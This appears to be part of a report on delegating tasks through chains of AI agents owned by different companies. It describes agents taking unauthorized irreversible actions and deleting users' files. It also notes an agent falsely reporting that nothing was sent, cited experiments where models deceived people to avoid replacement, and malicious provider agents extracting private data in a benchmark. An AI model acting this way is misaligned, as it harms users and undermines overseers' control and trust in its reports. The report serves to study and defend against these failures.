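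The prohibited combinations deal with a subtler kind of confused deputy. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to send email, but someone who tricks it into doing both can steal the documents without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* records what has happened in the session and blocks the second action in a prohibited pair. The rule blocked all 544 data-stealing attacks from a public benchmark, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was left off the prohibited list. The rule can't stop harm that needs only one permitted action, and 60.4% of the benchmark's 510 direct-harm attacks got through. These cases involve one agent's use of tools rather than handoffs between agents.

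The session also has a budget with six ceilings, which limit delegation depth, cumulative "blast radius" (a score for how much damage actions could do), irreversible effects, the sensitivity of data, combinations across domains, and computing cost. A ceiling can fall along the chain but never rise, and what the delegator has already used counts against the next agent's budget, so an agent can never reach more than the one before it. The author ran the reference implementation through 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs. All came out as expected, with 23 requests allowed and 76 denied.

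That guarantee holds between each agent and its own delegator, so two delegatees can still overspend together. Suppose A gives B a limit of €1,000 for flights and hotels, and gives T, which is writing to the hotel, €250 for a deposit. Each limit is lower than Ana's €1,200, and each handoff is a proper narrowing. But if both agents spend their full limits, Ana pays €1,250.

The other designs have the same gap. A can derive two macaroons from the same original, and both will be valid. Even one macaroon may allow too much spending, because the caveat "each payment is at most €1,000" permits three payments of €1,000 unless the card company keeps a running total. Liu and colleagues' draft covers only single lines of delegation, and B's token contains no record of T.

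One solution is to divide the money instead of copying the limit. If an agent has $b$ left to spend, the limits $b_j$ that it gives to its delegatees must satisfy

$$\sum_j b_j\le b.$$

After giving B €1,000, A can give T no more than €200. Each delegator can do this arithmetic alone, so the method works across any number of owners as long as all of them follow it. The drawback is that money can sit unused. If B finds a package for €700, T can't use the remaining €300 until B returns it.

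Alternatively, both agents can keep their generous limits and send every payment through a shared counter, a service that tracks the total and rejects any payment that would take it above €1,200. If B spends €1,000 first, the service rejects T's €250 deposit. This wastes none of the budget, but the service has to check each payment before it is made. It fails if the agency pays the airline from its own account and charges Ana's card the following day, since T may have spent its €250 by then.

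Prohibited combinations of actions have a similar limitation. *Bounded Agents* tracks them only within one session, and reports that an attacker can evade the check by reading data in one session and sending it in another. The design also assumes that a single gateway sees every action. If the assistant company, the agency and the insurer each have their own gateway, B could read Ana's passport in one company's session and C could send it out in another's, and no gateway would see both actions.

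### Limiting depth

A ceiling on delegation depth is simpler than a budget, but its effect depends on where the counting starts. If a ceiling of 2 applies to handoffs between agents, it blocks only D. If the counting starts from the human, as in *Bounded Agents*, it also blocks C.

The depth ceiling also doesn't stop agents from sharing data with agents beyond it. The authorization server will refuse to issue D a token for Ana's medical record, but C can fetch the record and send D a copy, so D can do the same work without any authority of its own. The ceiling doesn't limit how many agents one agent can engage directly, either. A could engage twenty without exceeding a depth of 1.

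Both objections date back at least to the debate recorded in *SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999). SPKI was an IETF project to design certificates that grant permissions directly to cryptographic keys. Its working group split into three camps over whether a certificate should limit further delegation.

One group wanted no control over whether people could share the permissions they were given. If Ana gives someone a permission but forbids them to share it, they can still lend out their private key or make requests on another person's behalf. The group argued that the ban wouldn't work and might encourage people to handle their keys carelessly.

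Others wanted a yes/no flag that sets whether the holder of a permission may pass it on. Ellison's example is the US Commerce Department, which might let manufacturers declare their own encryption software exportable. The department would want a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer, so it would need a way to stop a manufacturer from passing the permission to someone else.

The third camp wanted an integer that set how many more times a permission could be delegated, to stop it from spreading too far. This was SPKI's original design, but the group dropped it for two reasons. Nobody could predict the right number, because a user might always need one more level, for instance to create a temporary key for a laptop. The integer also gave only loose control over how far a permission spread, because anyone allowed to delegate it could still pass it to any number of others.

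The group chose the flag. It accepted the argument for having no control, but assumed that people would value their private keys too much to lend them, or would keep them in hardware that prevents copying. Someone could still sign requests for others, though the group thought a lack of network access might hinder this. That obstacle no longer exists, because C is permanently online and can relay requests for D at any time.

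The flag takes part in SPKI's rule for combining certificates. Suppose the first certificate says that issuer $I_1$ grants permissions $P_1$ to subject $S_1$ for the period $V_1$, with $D_1$ as its delegation flag, and a second says the same with subscript 2. They combine as

$$(I_1,S_1,D_1,P_1,V_1)+(I_2,S_2,D_2,P_2,V_2)\;\rightarrow\;(I_1,\,S_2,\,D_2,\,P_1\cap P_2,\,V_1\cap V_2),$$

provided that $S_1=I_2$, $D_1$ is true and neither intersection is empty. If the card company lets A pay and delegate, and A lets B pay without delegating, then B can pay the hotel but can't authorise C to do so.

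Ana's chain supports the case against integers. D exists because the insurer checks documents with a separate agent, and neither Ana nor A can know that. A ceiling of 2 would make her application fail because of how the insurer set up its software, while the same application would succeed with an insurer that uses one agent for everything. A flag is also imperfect, since it would forbid C to use its own company's checker as well as an outside agent. The Commerce Department worried about who received the permission next, which neither a flag nor an integer expresses directly.

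Liu and colleagues' draft allows both methods. Servers can mark certain permissions as non-delegable, and the draft recommends a default maximum of five handoffs, partly to limit the size of the token. Each record adds roughly 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five can take up to 5 kilobytes, and many web servers accept only about 8 kilobytes of request headers. A server can instead store the list elsewhere and put a link to it in the token, but then the clinic has to fetch the list.

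### Taking authority back

Suppose Ana cancels the trip and withdraws A's permission at noon. Under RFC 8693, B's and C's tokens may still work. Exchanging a token creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, and whether revoking the old one also revokes the new one depends on the implementation.

Under Liu and colleagues' draft, if Ana revokes her original authorization, every token derived from it becomes invalid. If A revokes its handoff to B, B's token and every token further down the chain become invalid, including C's and D's. But if someone revokes only B's token, no other token is affected, so C could carry on. A company that wants to shut down everything B started therefore has to revoke the handoff rather than the token.

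These rules work only if the clinic learns that a token has been revoked. It can ask the issuer whether each token in the chain is still valid, subscribe to revocation notices, or accept only tokens that expire quickly. The draft recommends lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes and says that checking every handoff may be impractical across domains.

Short token lifetimes can add up if the other companies' servers aren't notified of the revocation. Suppose every token lasts 15 minutes and B received its token at 11:59, a minute before Ana withdrew permission.

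| Time | Event | New token expires |
|---|---|---|
| 11:59 | B receives its token | 12:14 |
| 12:00 | Ana revokes A's permission | |
| 12:13 | B exchanges its token for one for C | 12:28 |
| 12:27 | C exchanges its token for one for D | 12:42 |

D can still read Ana's medical record 42 minutes after she withdrew permission, and a longer chain would extend the delay. If no token could outlast the one it came from, they would all expire by 12:14. RFC 8693 allows servers to enforce this limit but doesn't require it. SPKI enforces it automatically by intersecting the validity periods. Macaroons also enforce it automatically, because an agent can add an earlier expiry time but can't remove the original.

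The identity-chaining draft advises the agency's server not to give A a refresh token, a long-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens, because A could use it to keep renewing its access to the agency's systems after Ana had logged out of her assistant.

A revocation notice works only if it arrives. SPKI's designers rejected lists of revoked certificates that spread between computers at no fixed time, because an attacker could keep a revoked certificate in use by blocking the list. They instead required each list to have an expiry date, and a verifier without a current list had to reject the certificate. Notices between the agency's server and the insurer's have the same weakness if the insurer takes the lack of a notice to mean that the authority is still valid.

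A macaroon can avoid the need for notices. A could add a third-party caveat requiring fresh proof from the assistant company that the trip is still on. B, C and D can't remove the caveat, so each would need that proof before using the credential. Once Ana cancels, the assistant company stops issuing proofs, and the credential becomes useless along the whole chain as the last proofs expire, even if the agency and the insurer never pass on the news. However, the service issuing the proofs has to be online whenever an agent needs one, and the assistant company can see each request from agents further down the chain. Bookings B has already made stay in place, and A still has to ask the agency to cancel them.

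## What happens to instructions as they are passed on

A credential can enforce only the limits built into it. The agents pass on Ana's other wishes, such as her condition about non-refundable payments, in ordinary sentences that each agent rewrites for the next. Suppose A tells B that the customer wants four nights in Porto for under €1,200 and would like to hear about any non-refundable items. B then tells C to issue insurance for a four-night trip that the customer has approved. C issues a policy with a non-refundable premium and charges Ana's card without anyone asking her.

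Constraint loss occurs when a user's restriction weakens or disappears as agents restate a task. The agents kept the goal through both handoffs because they needed it. C can't write a policy without a destination and dates, so it would have asked B for them if they had been missing. C had no such reason to ask about a missing restriction, because its instructions made sense without it. Ana's condition also changed gradually. A turned a requirement for her consent into a wish to be informed, and B replaced that with her approval of the trip, which didn't cover the premium.

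### Five kinds of constraint drift

*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) places this in a wider category called constraint drift, in which a safety-critical restriction loses its "operational force" while a system of agents works. A restriction has operational force if the agent has it when acting, if it is attached to the permission the agent is using, if someone can check the action's effects against it, and if someone can later reconstruct why the system allowed the action. Drift occurs when any of these weakens. Ana's condition could therefore remain in her chat with A, and even appear in A's final summary, without affecting any payment.

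The paper describes five kinds of drift, with examples from programming agents.

| Kind of drift | What goes wrong | Example from programming | Example from Ana's trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A summary or stored note omits or blurs the restriction | "Do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | A's notes on its chat with Ana leave out her condition |
| Authority | Permission widens at a handoff | Permission to read becomes permission to edit live settings | B treats permission to search for fares as permission to buy one |
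| Information flow | Private content reaches the wrong place | A secret access key ends up in a message between agents | B mentions Ana's illness to the hotel |
| Accountability | The log lacks evidence that someone authorised the action | Nobody can justify a file deletion | The agency's log shows a payment but not whether Ana agreed |
| Utility-induced | Breaking the restriction makes the task look more successful | An agent deletes a failing test and reports success | B buys a non-refundable fare to stay within the budget |

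The kinds overlap, and Li and colleagues don't present the list as complete. They illustrate information-flow drift with 4,979 recorded runs of multi-agent systems that handled private data. Filtering the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 27.2% of runs to 2.9%, but the agents' messages to each other still leaked in 68.8% of runs. Also checking every message and memory entry reduced message leaks to 3.3%. The researchers applied the filters to old recordings, so the agents couldn't react to them. The recordings also couldn't show whether permissions widen at a handoff.

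### Adding supervisors and adding peers

In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on handoffs, using 600 office tasks in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks for some preparatory work and reserves the later steps for their own approval. For example, one user asks the agents to check supplier payments and prepare a batch for approval. The agents also have tools to issue the payments, email the suppliers and update the accounts, but the user has reserved those actions. The tasks average 4.26 required steps and 3.19 reserved actions, and 99% of the reserved actions are irreversible. Nobody attacks or tries to trick the agents, so any overstepping comes from ordinary work.

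The researchers tried nine arrangements of agents. In the simplest, one agent worked alone. Three were peer networks, in which two, four or eight equal agents could hand the task to one another. Another three were trees with one, two or three levels of supervisors (delegation depths of 1, 2 and 3), where each supervisor delegated to two agents below it and the lowest level consisted of workers. The last two gave specialised roles to the agents in the four-peer network and the depth-2 tree.

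Five of the six model configurations used the same model for every agent: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. The sixth put Sol in charge of Nano agents. Every team had one owner and one principal, so the experiment contains no ownership or principal crossings. Averaged over the five single-model configurations, the results were:

| Arrangement | Agents | Tasks with an unauthorized action | Tasks with every required step completed |
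|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Peers | 2 | 0.8% | 87.0% |
| Peers | 4 | 0.8% | 86.3% |
| Peers | 8 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 3 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 7 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 15 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Going from one level of supervisors to three raised completion by 4.6 points and unauthorized actions by 17.1 points. The third level alone added 8.1 points of unauthorized actions and less than half a point of completion. Adding peers changed little. Specialised roles didn't help the two-level tree either, even though one worker's job was to check compliance. The tree's rate of unauthorized actions was 12.6% with the roles, slightly higher than without them.

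These figures don't isolate the effect of depth. A deeper tree also has more agents, handoffs and tool calls, and Xu and colleagues attribute their results to all of these together, which limits what the experiment implies for classifying systems by depth. Their published counts allow a rough check of whether more tool calls explain the increase in unauthorized ones. The average run made about 15 calls with one level of supervisors, 33 with two and 69 with three. About 0.5% of calls were unauthorized with one level, and about 1.1% with two or three. The extra calls can therefore account for the increase in unauthorized calls between two and three levels, but only part of the increase between one and two. They also don't explain the gap between trees and peer networks, in which only about 0.1% of calls were unauthorized.

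The peer networks are an imperfect comparison for other reasons. A peer run could include at most six handoffs, and runs with eight peers made no more tool calls than runs with two, so adding peers added very little activity. Workers in the trees were also told to complete their part "end-to-end" and use all the relevant tools, while peers were not. This instruction might have encouraged the workers to finish more tasks and to overstep more often.

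### When the restriction arrives and the agent breaks it

Differences in constraint loss are far too small to explain why the three-level tree took unauthorized actions more than 20 times as often as the peers. To measure constraint loss, Xu and colleagues had a language model read the handoffs and judge whether the restriction had weakened or vanished before an agent acted. The measured rate averaged about 10% in peer runs and 10% to 15% in runs with generic trees.

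In some configurations, most unauthorized actions happened without any constraint loss that the judge could find. Qwen's three-level tree took an unauthorized action in 33.5% of tasks, but the judge found constraint loss in only 1.3%. So in at least 32% of tasks, the agents broke a restriction that had apparently reached them intact. For Gemini's three-level tree, the rates were 23.0% and 1.0%. The judge caught 83% of the losses that humans had labelled in a separate set of runs, and it would have to have missed a far larger share here to explain the gap. If its verdicts are roughly right, clearer handoffs alone would not have prevented most of these violations.

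Sol showed the reverse pattern. When Sol filled every position, the judge found constraint loss in 35% to 63.5% of tree runs, yet the teams took unauthorized actions in at most 1.5% of tasks at any depth. The workers usually stopped after the preparatory work even when nobody had told them to.

That restraint did not hold when Nano agents replaced the Sol agents below the lead. The mixed team took unauthorized actions in an average of 24.9% of tasks across the four trees, compared with 1.0% for all-Sol teams and 9.4% for all-Nano teams. The combination was worse than either model alone, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the problem. A company might choose such a team to save money, using an expensive model to plan the work and cheaper ones to carry it out.

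The all-Sol results are less certain than the others. Xu and colleagues report that every configuration ran all 600 tasks, but their token and loss counts for all-Sol teams match only 200 tasks per arrangement. They also ran each task only once per condition, so chance could explain small differences. For example, Sol worked alone in two of the configurations and took unauthorized actions in 1.0% of tasks in one and 0.0% in the other.

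Two of the mixed team's runs show how the restriction disappeared. In the first, a doctor wanted a draft consultation note to sign before it went back to the referring doctor. Sol wrote a handoff message of about 1,700 characters that included an instruction to mark the note for signature, but left out that nobody could send it yet. Three Nano workers each sent the note to the referring doctor, released it to the patient and filed it in an outside record system. As with Ana's condition, the instruction still mentioned approval but no longer required it before the action.

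In the second run, a school had requested a child's immunization record, and the user wanted a nurse to review it first. Sol passed on this restriction correctly, but the supervisor below it forwarded an empty message to two workers, and both sent the record to the school. In another branch, where the restriction arrived, the agents stopped at the draft and asked the user. Sol then wrongly reported that nobody had sent anything. The empty message looks more like a software fault than a bad paraphrase. In this system, a handoff carries whatever the sender wrote immediately before it, so a supervisor that writes nothing before delegating sends an empty message.

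Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on human organisations for the instructions that an agent carries out without question. They argue that small misunderstandings spread more easily along a chain when every agent has a wide zone, and they recommend that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. The Nano workers that sent the note and the record behaved as if their zones were very wide. But an agent can also be too hesitant. If C questioned every sentence about consent, Ana would have to approve her own trip repeatedly.

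### The Codex deletions

Xu and colleagues motivate their work with an incident from July 2026. Matt Shumer, an investor, reported that Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory while working in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, an agent reviewing the work got the directory's location wrong during a cleanup and ran a command that permanently deletes files.

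The incident involved several agents, but it isn't clear that a handoff lost one of Shumer's restrictions. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who explained that in the handful of cases OpenAI investigated, the model had most commonly tried to change the home directory setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This usually happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers without a sandbox, which confines a program to a limited area. A wrong location can cause this kind of damage even if every agent knows what the user has forbidden.

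*OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) covers another report from the same month, which involved a faulty handoff. The developer Joey Kudish said that Sol finished his task and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. Sol gave another agent a wrong or incomplete location, and that agent started deleting files from his home directory. The handoff garbled the location, but Sol had already decided to start the cleanup. Ticong also describes a case from OpenAI's own testing, in which a user approved the deletion of three named virtual machines and the agent, unable to find them, deleted three others without asking. Ticong doesn't mention a handoff in that case.

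OpenAI responded by adding safeguards and steering users towards safer permission settings, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. These settings can protect a home directory from deletion, whether the cause is a lost restriction or a mistyped location.

### Does every handoff lose a little more?

People often compare a chain of agents to a game of telephone, in which each player distorts the message slightly. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, express the idea as a formula. If each handoff preserves the principal's intent with probability $1-\varepsilon$, then the share lost after $k$ handoffs is

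$$L(k)=1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.03$, a chain loses 8.7% after three handoffs, 14.1% after five and 26.3% after ten. These figures are also the probability that a single restriction, such as Ana's, has disappeared. Darapaneni and colleagues call the formula a conceptual model and don't claim to have estimated $\varepsilon$ from data. They also note that their analysis assumes the principal is a single organisation.

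If the formula holds, deeper trees should lose more restrictions. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, the loss should rise from 3% at one level to 8.7% at three. In MasDrift, the single-model teams' average losses were 14.7% at one level, 10.4% at two and 12.9% at three, with no steady increase.

The formula also predicts where a restriction should first disappear. Among chains that lose it within three handoffs, the share that first lose it at handoff $j$ is

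$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{j-1}}{1-(1-\varepsilon)^3}.$$

| First loss | Formula with $\varepsilon=0.03$ | MasDrift, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| First handoff | 34% | 71.9% |
| Second handoff | 33% | 7.4% |
| Third handoff (or later, in MasDrift) | 32% | 20.7% |

Changing $\varepsilon$ doesn't solve the problem. For 71.9% of first losses to occur at the first handoff, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.70, and 97% of chains would then lose the restriction within three handoffs. But the highest loss rate in any three-level configuration was 67.5%, and four of the six configurations had rates below 10%.

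The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark seems to number handoffs in the order they happen rather than by depth. No path in a one-level tree contains a second handoff, yet 11.7% of first losses in those trees occur at "handoff 2". A three-level tree needs 14 downward handoffs to reach every agent. If each had a 3% chance of losing the restriction, the first handoff would account for only about 9% of first losses, so the formula would fit even worse.

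There are better reasons to be careful with the 71.9% figure. By the published loss rates, about six in seven of the losses at three levels come from teams led by Sol, so the figure may mostly reflect how Sol rewrites requests. Losses in DeepSeek teams were more spread out, with 52.7% at the first handoff and 44.5% at the second across all arrangements. The published counts also don't fully agree, since Xu and colleagues locate 733 losses for Qwen but its reported loss rate implies only about 55. Most of the surplus seems to be in the peer networks, but the mismatch still casts some doubt on the details.

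A formula with separate rates for the first handoff and later ones would fit better:

$$L(k)=1-(1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)^{k-1}.$$

Suppose a chain loses 8.7% after three handoffs, with 72% of that loss at the first. Then $\varepsilon_1$ is about 0.063 and $\varepsilon_2$ about 0.013. After ten handoffs, the chain would lose about 17%, compared with 26% if every handoff lost the same fraction. The most useful place to check Ana's instructions would be A's first message to B.

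This may not hold when each handoff leads to another company. B writes a new request for the insurer, in the agency's own format and for its own purposes, rather than forwarding A's message to C. This handoff might carry as much risk as the first. MasDrift can't settle this because all its agents have the same owner.

Errors accumulate in some kinds of delegated work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), models edited the same documents 20 times, and even the three best had corrupted an average of 25% of the content by the end. However, one model did all the edits in each run, so the study measures damage from repeated editing rather than from handoffs between agents.

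### Going back to the original request

Xu and colleagues tested two defences. The first, re-anchoring, checks each action against the user's original request instead of the instructions passed down the chain. Before work starts, a separate agent reads the request and the list of available tools, then writes a rule for each tool. The rule states the tool's scope (what it may do) and whether the agents may use it now, only after the user's approval, or never. When an agent tries to use a tool, a checker outside the chain compares the attempt with the rule.

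Let $\zeta$ be 0 if the agent may use the tool now, 1 if it needs approval and 2 if it may never use the tool. Let $\rho$ be 0 if the attempt fits the scope, 1 if that is unclear and 2 if it doesn't fit. The checker computes

$$v=\max(\rho,\zeta)$$

and allows the action if $v=0$, asks the user if $v=1$ and refuses if $v=2$. Say the rule for a payment tool allows payments for Ana's trip, but only after she approves them. For a hotel in Porto, $\rho=0$ and $\zeta=1$, so the checker asks Ana. For a hotel in Madrid, $\rho=2$ and the checker refuses. It doesn't matter whether B told its delegatee that Ana had already agreed.

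Ana's actual condition is awkward to express with only one rule for each tool. If the rule for payments requires approval, she has to approve refundable bookings too. If it allows only refundable bookings, the checker blocks non-refundable ones without giving her the chance to approve them. One solution is to have separate tools for refundable and non-refundable payments.

The second defence passes the rules along the chain of agents. At each handoff, a language model narrows the delegator's policy to suit the next agent's part of the work, and ordinary code makes sure that the policy never becomes more permissive. This resembles credential attenuation, except that the model chooses the restrictions.

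| Configuration | Unauthorized actions without a defence | With re-anchoring | Change in completion with re-anchoring | Change in completion with a carried policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5% | 5.1% | +0.7 points | −6.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6% | 3.1% | −1.9 points | −29.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2% | 2.0% | +1.1 points | −5.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 5.2% | −4.1 points | −11.4 points |
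| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6% | 0.4% | −1.2 points | −8.0 points |
| Sol leading Nano | 12.5% | 2.0% | −4.5 points | −36.3 points |

These are averages over the eight arrangements with more than one agent. The carried policy almost eliminated unauthorized actions, leaving 0.2% for Gemini and 0.0% for the others. But it did so by stopping agents from doing the work, blocking up to 54.5% of the required tool calls, compared with at most 3.5% for re-anchoring.

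The carried policy failed because the model that narrowed it had to guess which tools the agents further down would need. The model was given the policy, the next agent's role and that agent's part of the task, but not the user's original request. Later agents could not restore a tool once the model had disabled it. If every agent had passed on the policy unchanged, the checker would have applied the same rules as in re-anchoring and reached the same verdicts. The experiment is evidence against letting agents guess at restrictions, but not against sending the original rules along with a task.

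Re-anchoring might be more effective with a real user than it appears in the table. The test had no user, so the software automatically approved every request for confirmation, and most of the remaining unauthorized actions followed such an approval. Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if the user had refused every time. Unauthorized actions fell to 0.1% or less, while completion fell by at most another 1.1 points in five configurations and by another 5.8 points for all-Sol teams. The calculation doesn't account for a real user approving some requests, or for any new plan an agent might have made after a refusal.

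Re-anchoring reduced constraint loss as well, from more than 44% to about 1% in both configurations led by Sol. The checker may not account for the whole reduction, because the defended agents also received extra instructions about the policy. All the tasks were in English and used simulated office tools, so the results may differ for programming or the open web. The experiment also didn't include an agent trying to evade the rules.

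### Re-anchoring across owners

In MasDrift, one system had the user's request and information about every tool, and it could block any action. No company in Ana's chain is in that position, so any account of how re-anchoring might work there is an inference from the defence's design, not an experimental result.

B, C and D would first need a trustworthy copy of Ana's restrictions. A could attach a signed copy of her original words to the task, but they include the most she is willing to pay, which the travel agency could use when it sets its price. A could instead send only her condition about non-refundable payments, but it would then have to decide which of her words count as restrictions, and so would be restating her instructions at the first handoff.

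The companies would also need a shared description of what their agents can do. The rule-writing agent in MasDrift could see the complete list of tools, but A can't see B's tools. The agency could publish a list of its consequential actions, such as charging a card or sharing a passport, without revealing the rest of its software. Or the agency could write its own rules from Ana's signed restrictions, as long as both companies agree on what "non-refundable" means.

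Someone must then be able to stop the action. Only the agency can put a checker in front of its own booking tools. If the assistant company checks bookings instead, B has to send the company the details of each one and wait for an answer, and A still has to trust B not to book without asking. Payments are easier to control because they go through Ana's card company, which can refuse a charge whatever B has told C.

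Finally, the agents need a way to ask Ana. If C's question passes through B and A, either could turn "Do you accept a non-refundable premium of €60?" into "Do you want travel insurance?" C's wording should therefore reach her unchanged, and her answer should cover only that premium.

Li and colleagues propose a format that could carry some of this information. Each restriction would become a signed record containing a fingerprint of the original wording, a test that software can run, the situations in which it applies, a version number and an expiry date. A governance layer would sign the current rules and check every critical action. The assistant company, the agency and the insurer would have to run that layer together or accept one another's checks. Software could test whether Ana has approved a particular payment, but it could not easily test "be careful with my passport". For restrictions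 like that, Li and colleagues would still rely on written policy, human review or a request for guidance.

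## When the engaged agent works for someone else

Some teams of agents in MasDrift broke a user's restriction in a third of their tasks, even though they had nothing to gain by ignoring it. B may have an incentive to ignore Ana's condition, because if the agency earns more on non-refundable packages, its profits rise whenever that condition is dropped.

T, the translation agent, has no such stake in the trip. The agency also knows things A doesn't, such as which hotels pay it the most, and it can profit from what A tells it. If A mentions that Ana has to be in Porto by Friday for a wedding, B has less reason to offer a discount.

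*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes the same difficulty in corporate purchasing. A buying agent needs to know its company's stock levels and price limits to negotiate well, but a message that hints at low stock or a tight deadline can give the supplier bargaining power. The paper proposes letting the agent have this information and checking each message before it leaves the company, with rules that depend on the recipient and on whether the offer is binding.

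### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. One party delegates to another that has different interests and better information, and the result falls short of what the first party wanted, a shortfall known as agency loss. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the theory fits any system in which one language model delegates to others. They use "principal" for whoever delegates, so in their terms A would be B's principal, although B acts for the agency.

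Hidden information causes trouble before A engages anyone. Suppose two agencies publish identical Agent Cards. One ranks hotels by guests' reviews and charges a €30 fee, while the other ranks them by commission and charges nothing. A can't see either ranking rule, so it picks the free agency. If most assistants do the same, the first agency has to start taking commissions or lose its customers. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is the used-car market, where buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay extra for one. A warranty can help. The first agency could promise to refund the difference if Ana finds the same room for less. An agency that steers customers towards overpriced hotels would find that promise expensive to keep.

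Hidden action, or moral hazard, begins once B has the job. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with the owner of a gold mine who can't see how hard a miner works, and the same reasoning applies to B. Say that a thorough search of the airlines costs the agency €5 and raises the chance of finding a fare €90 cheaper from 1/3 to 2/3. If A pays a flat fee, the agency gains nothing by searching. If A adds a bonus $b$ for finding the cheaper fare, a search is worthwhile for the agency when

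$$\tfrac{2}{3}b-5>\tfrac{1}{3}b,\qquad\text{that is, when } b>15.$$

With a bonus of €18, Ana can expect to save $\tfrac{2}{3}(90-18)=48$ euros, compared with €30 under the flat fee. The bonus works only because A can see the price. It gives B no reason to take care over anything A can't check, and it could leave Ana worse off, because the easiest way to find a cheaper fare is often to choose a non-refundable one.

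Rauba and colleagues focus mainly on a supervisor whose specialised agents develop goals of their own. They cite experiments in which models deceived people to avoid being replaced. Applying the theory to Ana's chain goes further than they do, but it needs a weaker assumption, since B can follow the agency's instructions perfectly and still cost Ana money.

The theory also applies more cleanly between companies because the assistant company and the agency can sign an ordinary contract. Rauba and colleagues concede that a "contract" between two language models is hard to define, which blurs the line between what an agent hides before the contract and what it does afterwards. One objection to the theory is that better technology will let a supervisor observe everything its agents do. Rauba and colleagues reply that monitoring is costly and that a model's internal computations are hard to interpret.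 The objection has little force between companies, because the agency can also choose to keep B opaque.

### Where the comparison with human contractors fails

Human travel agents take commissions too, and the usual remedies (warranties, bonuses, penalties, a reputation to lose) still work on the agency, but not directly on B. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an AI agent faces no real consequences for breaking a standard of conduct, and may not know the standard unless someone has stated it. An employee who invented a rival buyer to hurry a customer would know they could be fired for it. B might invent one because it was instructed to close sales, even if nobody at the agency wanted it to lie. Penalizing the agency helps only if the agency notices the problem and changes B's instructions or model.

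The framework lists other tactics that can emerge this way. An agent may exaggerate its needs or claim to have finished work it hasn't done, or it may deal fairly until the stakes are high and then break its word. Records of past conduct discourage these tactics, but only if an agent can't return under a new name.

Patience is another difference. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), nine models took part in 9,840 negotiations between a buyer who knew the level of demand and a seller who didn't. How patient the agents were instructed to be affected the division of gains more than any other factor, accounting for 90% of the explained variance. A person with a wedding on Friday finds it hard to bargain as though time didn't matter, but the assistant company can instruct A to do so. In the study, though, the best setting varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

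### What assistants disclose to a provider's agent

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is a benchmark that closely resembles the handoff from A to B. A user's assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or a set of insurance policies by talking to a service provider's agent. The benchmark has 12 invented users, four for each domain, with emails, medical histories, calendars and bank records. The provider's agent has between 158 and 184 options to sell, and it is malicious. It makes 611 attempts to extract private information and 253 attempts to get the assistant to act against the user's wishes, for example by buying unnecessary extras, cancelling existing plans or sending harmful emails. It gives plausible reasons for its requests and usually makes them after the two agents have made some progress together.

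A privacy attack succeeds if the private details appear in the assistant's messages to the provider. The other attacks, which Gomaa and colleagues call security attacks, succeed if the unwanted item ends up in the plan or the assistant takes the unauthorised action. The results for travel were:

| Assistant's model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed during privacy attacks |
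|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Gomaa and colleagues give headline ranges of 37% to 88% for privacy and 2% to 60% for security. These ranges combine travel results with averages over all three domains, so two models in the table fall below 37% for privacy. For the smaller set of models tested in every domain, the averages were about 64% for privacy and 33% for security.

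The models that planned best generally leaked the most. But Sonnet 4 completed nearly as much of the plan as GPT-5 with far fewer leaks, so a good plan doesn't require GPT-5's level of disclosure.

Assistants did worst when they should have given a summary instead of details. An insurer may need to know roughly what Ana's belongings are worth, but it doesn't need an itemised list. In the insurance domain, Sonnet 4 disclosed the details in 94% of such cases, and it disclosed 58% of the items that had nothing to do with insurance. Attacks on health information succeeded 96% of the time in insurance and 50% in real estate. This suggests that C is better placed than B to learn more than it needs, because C has an obvious reason to ask about illness.

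These rates measure what happens when a provider's agent tries to exploit an assistant, not how often real providers try. The assistants also had no trusted source for checking a claim such as "our procedure requires this document".

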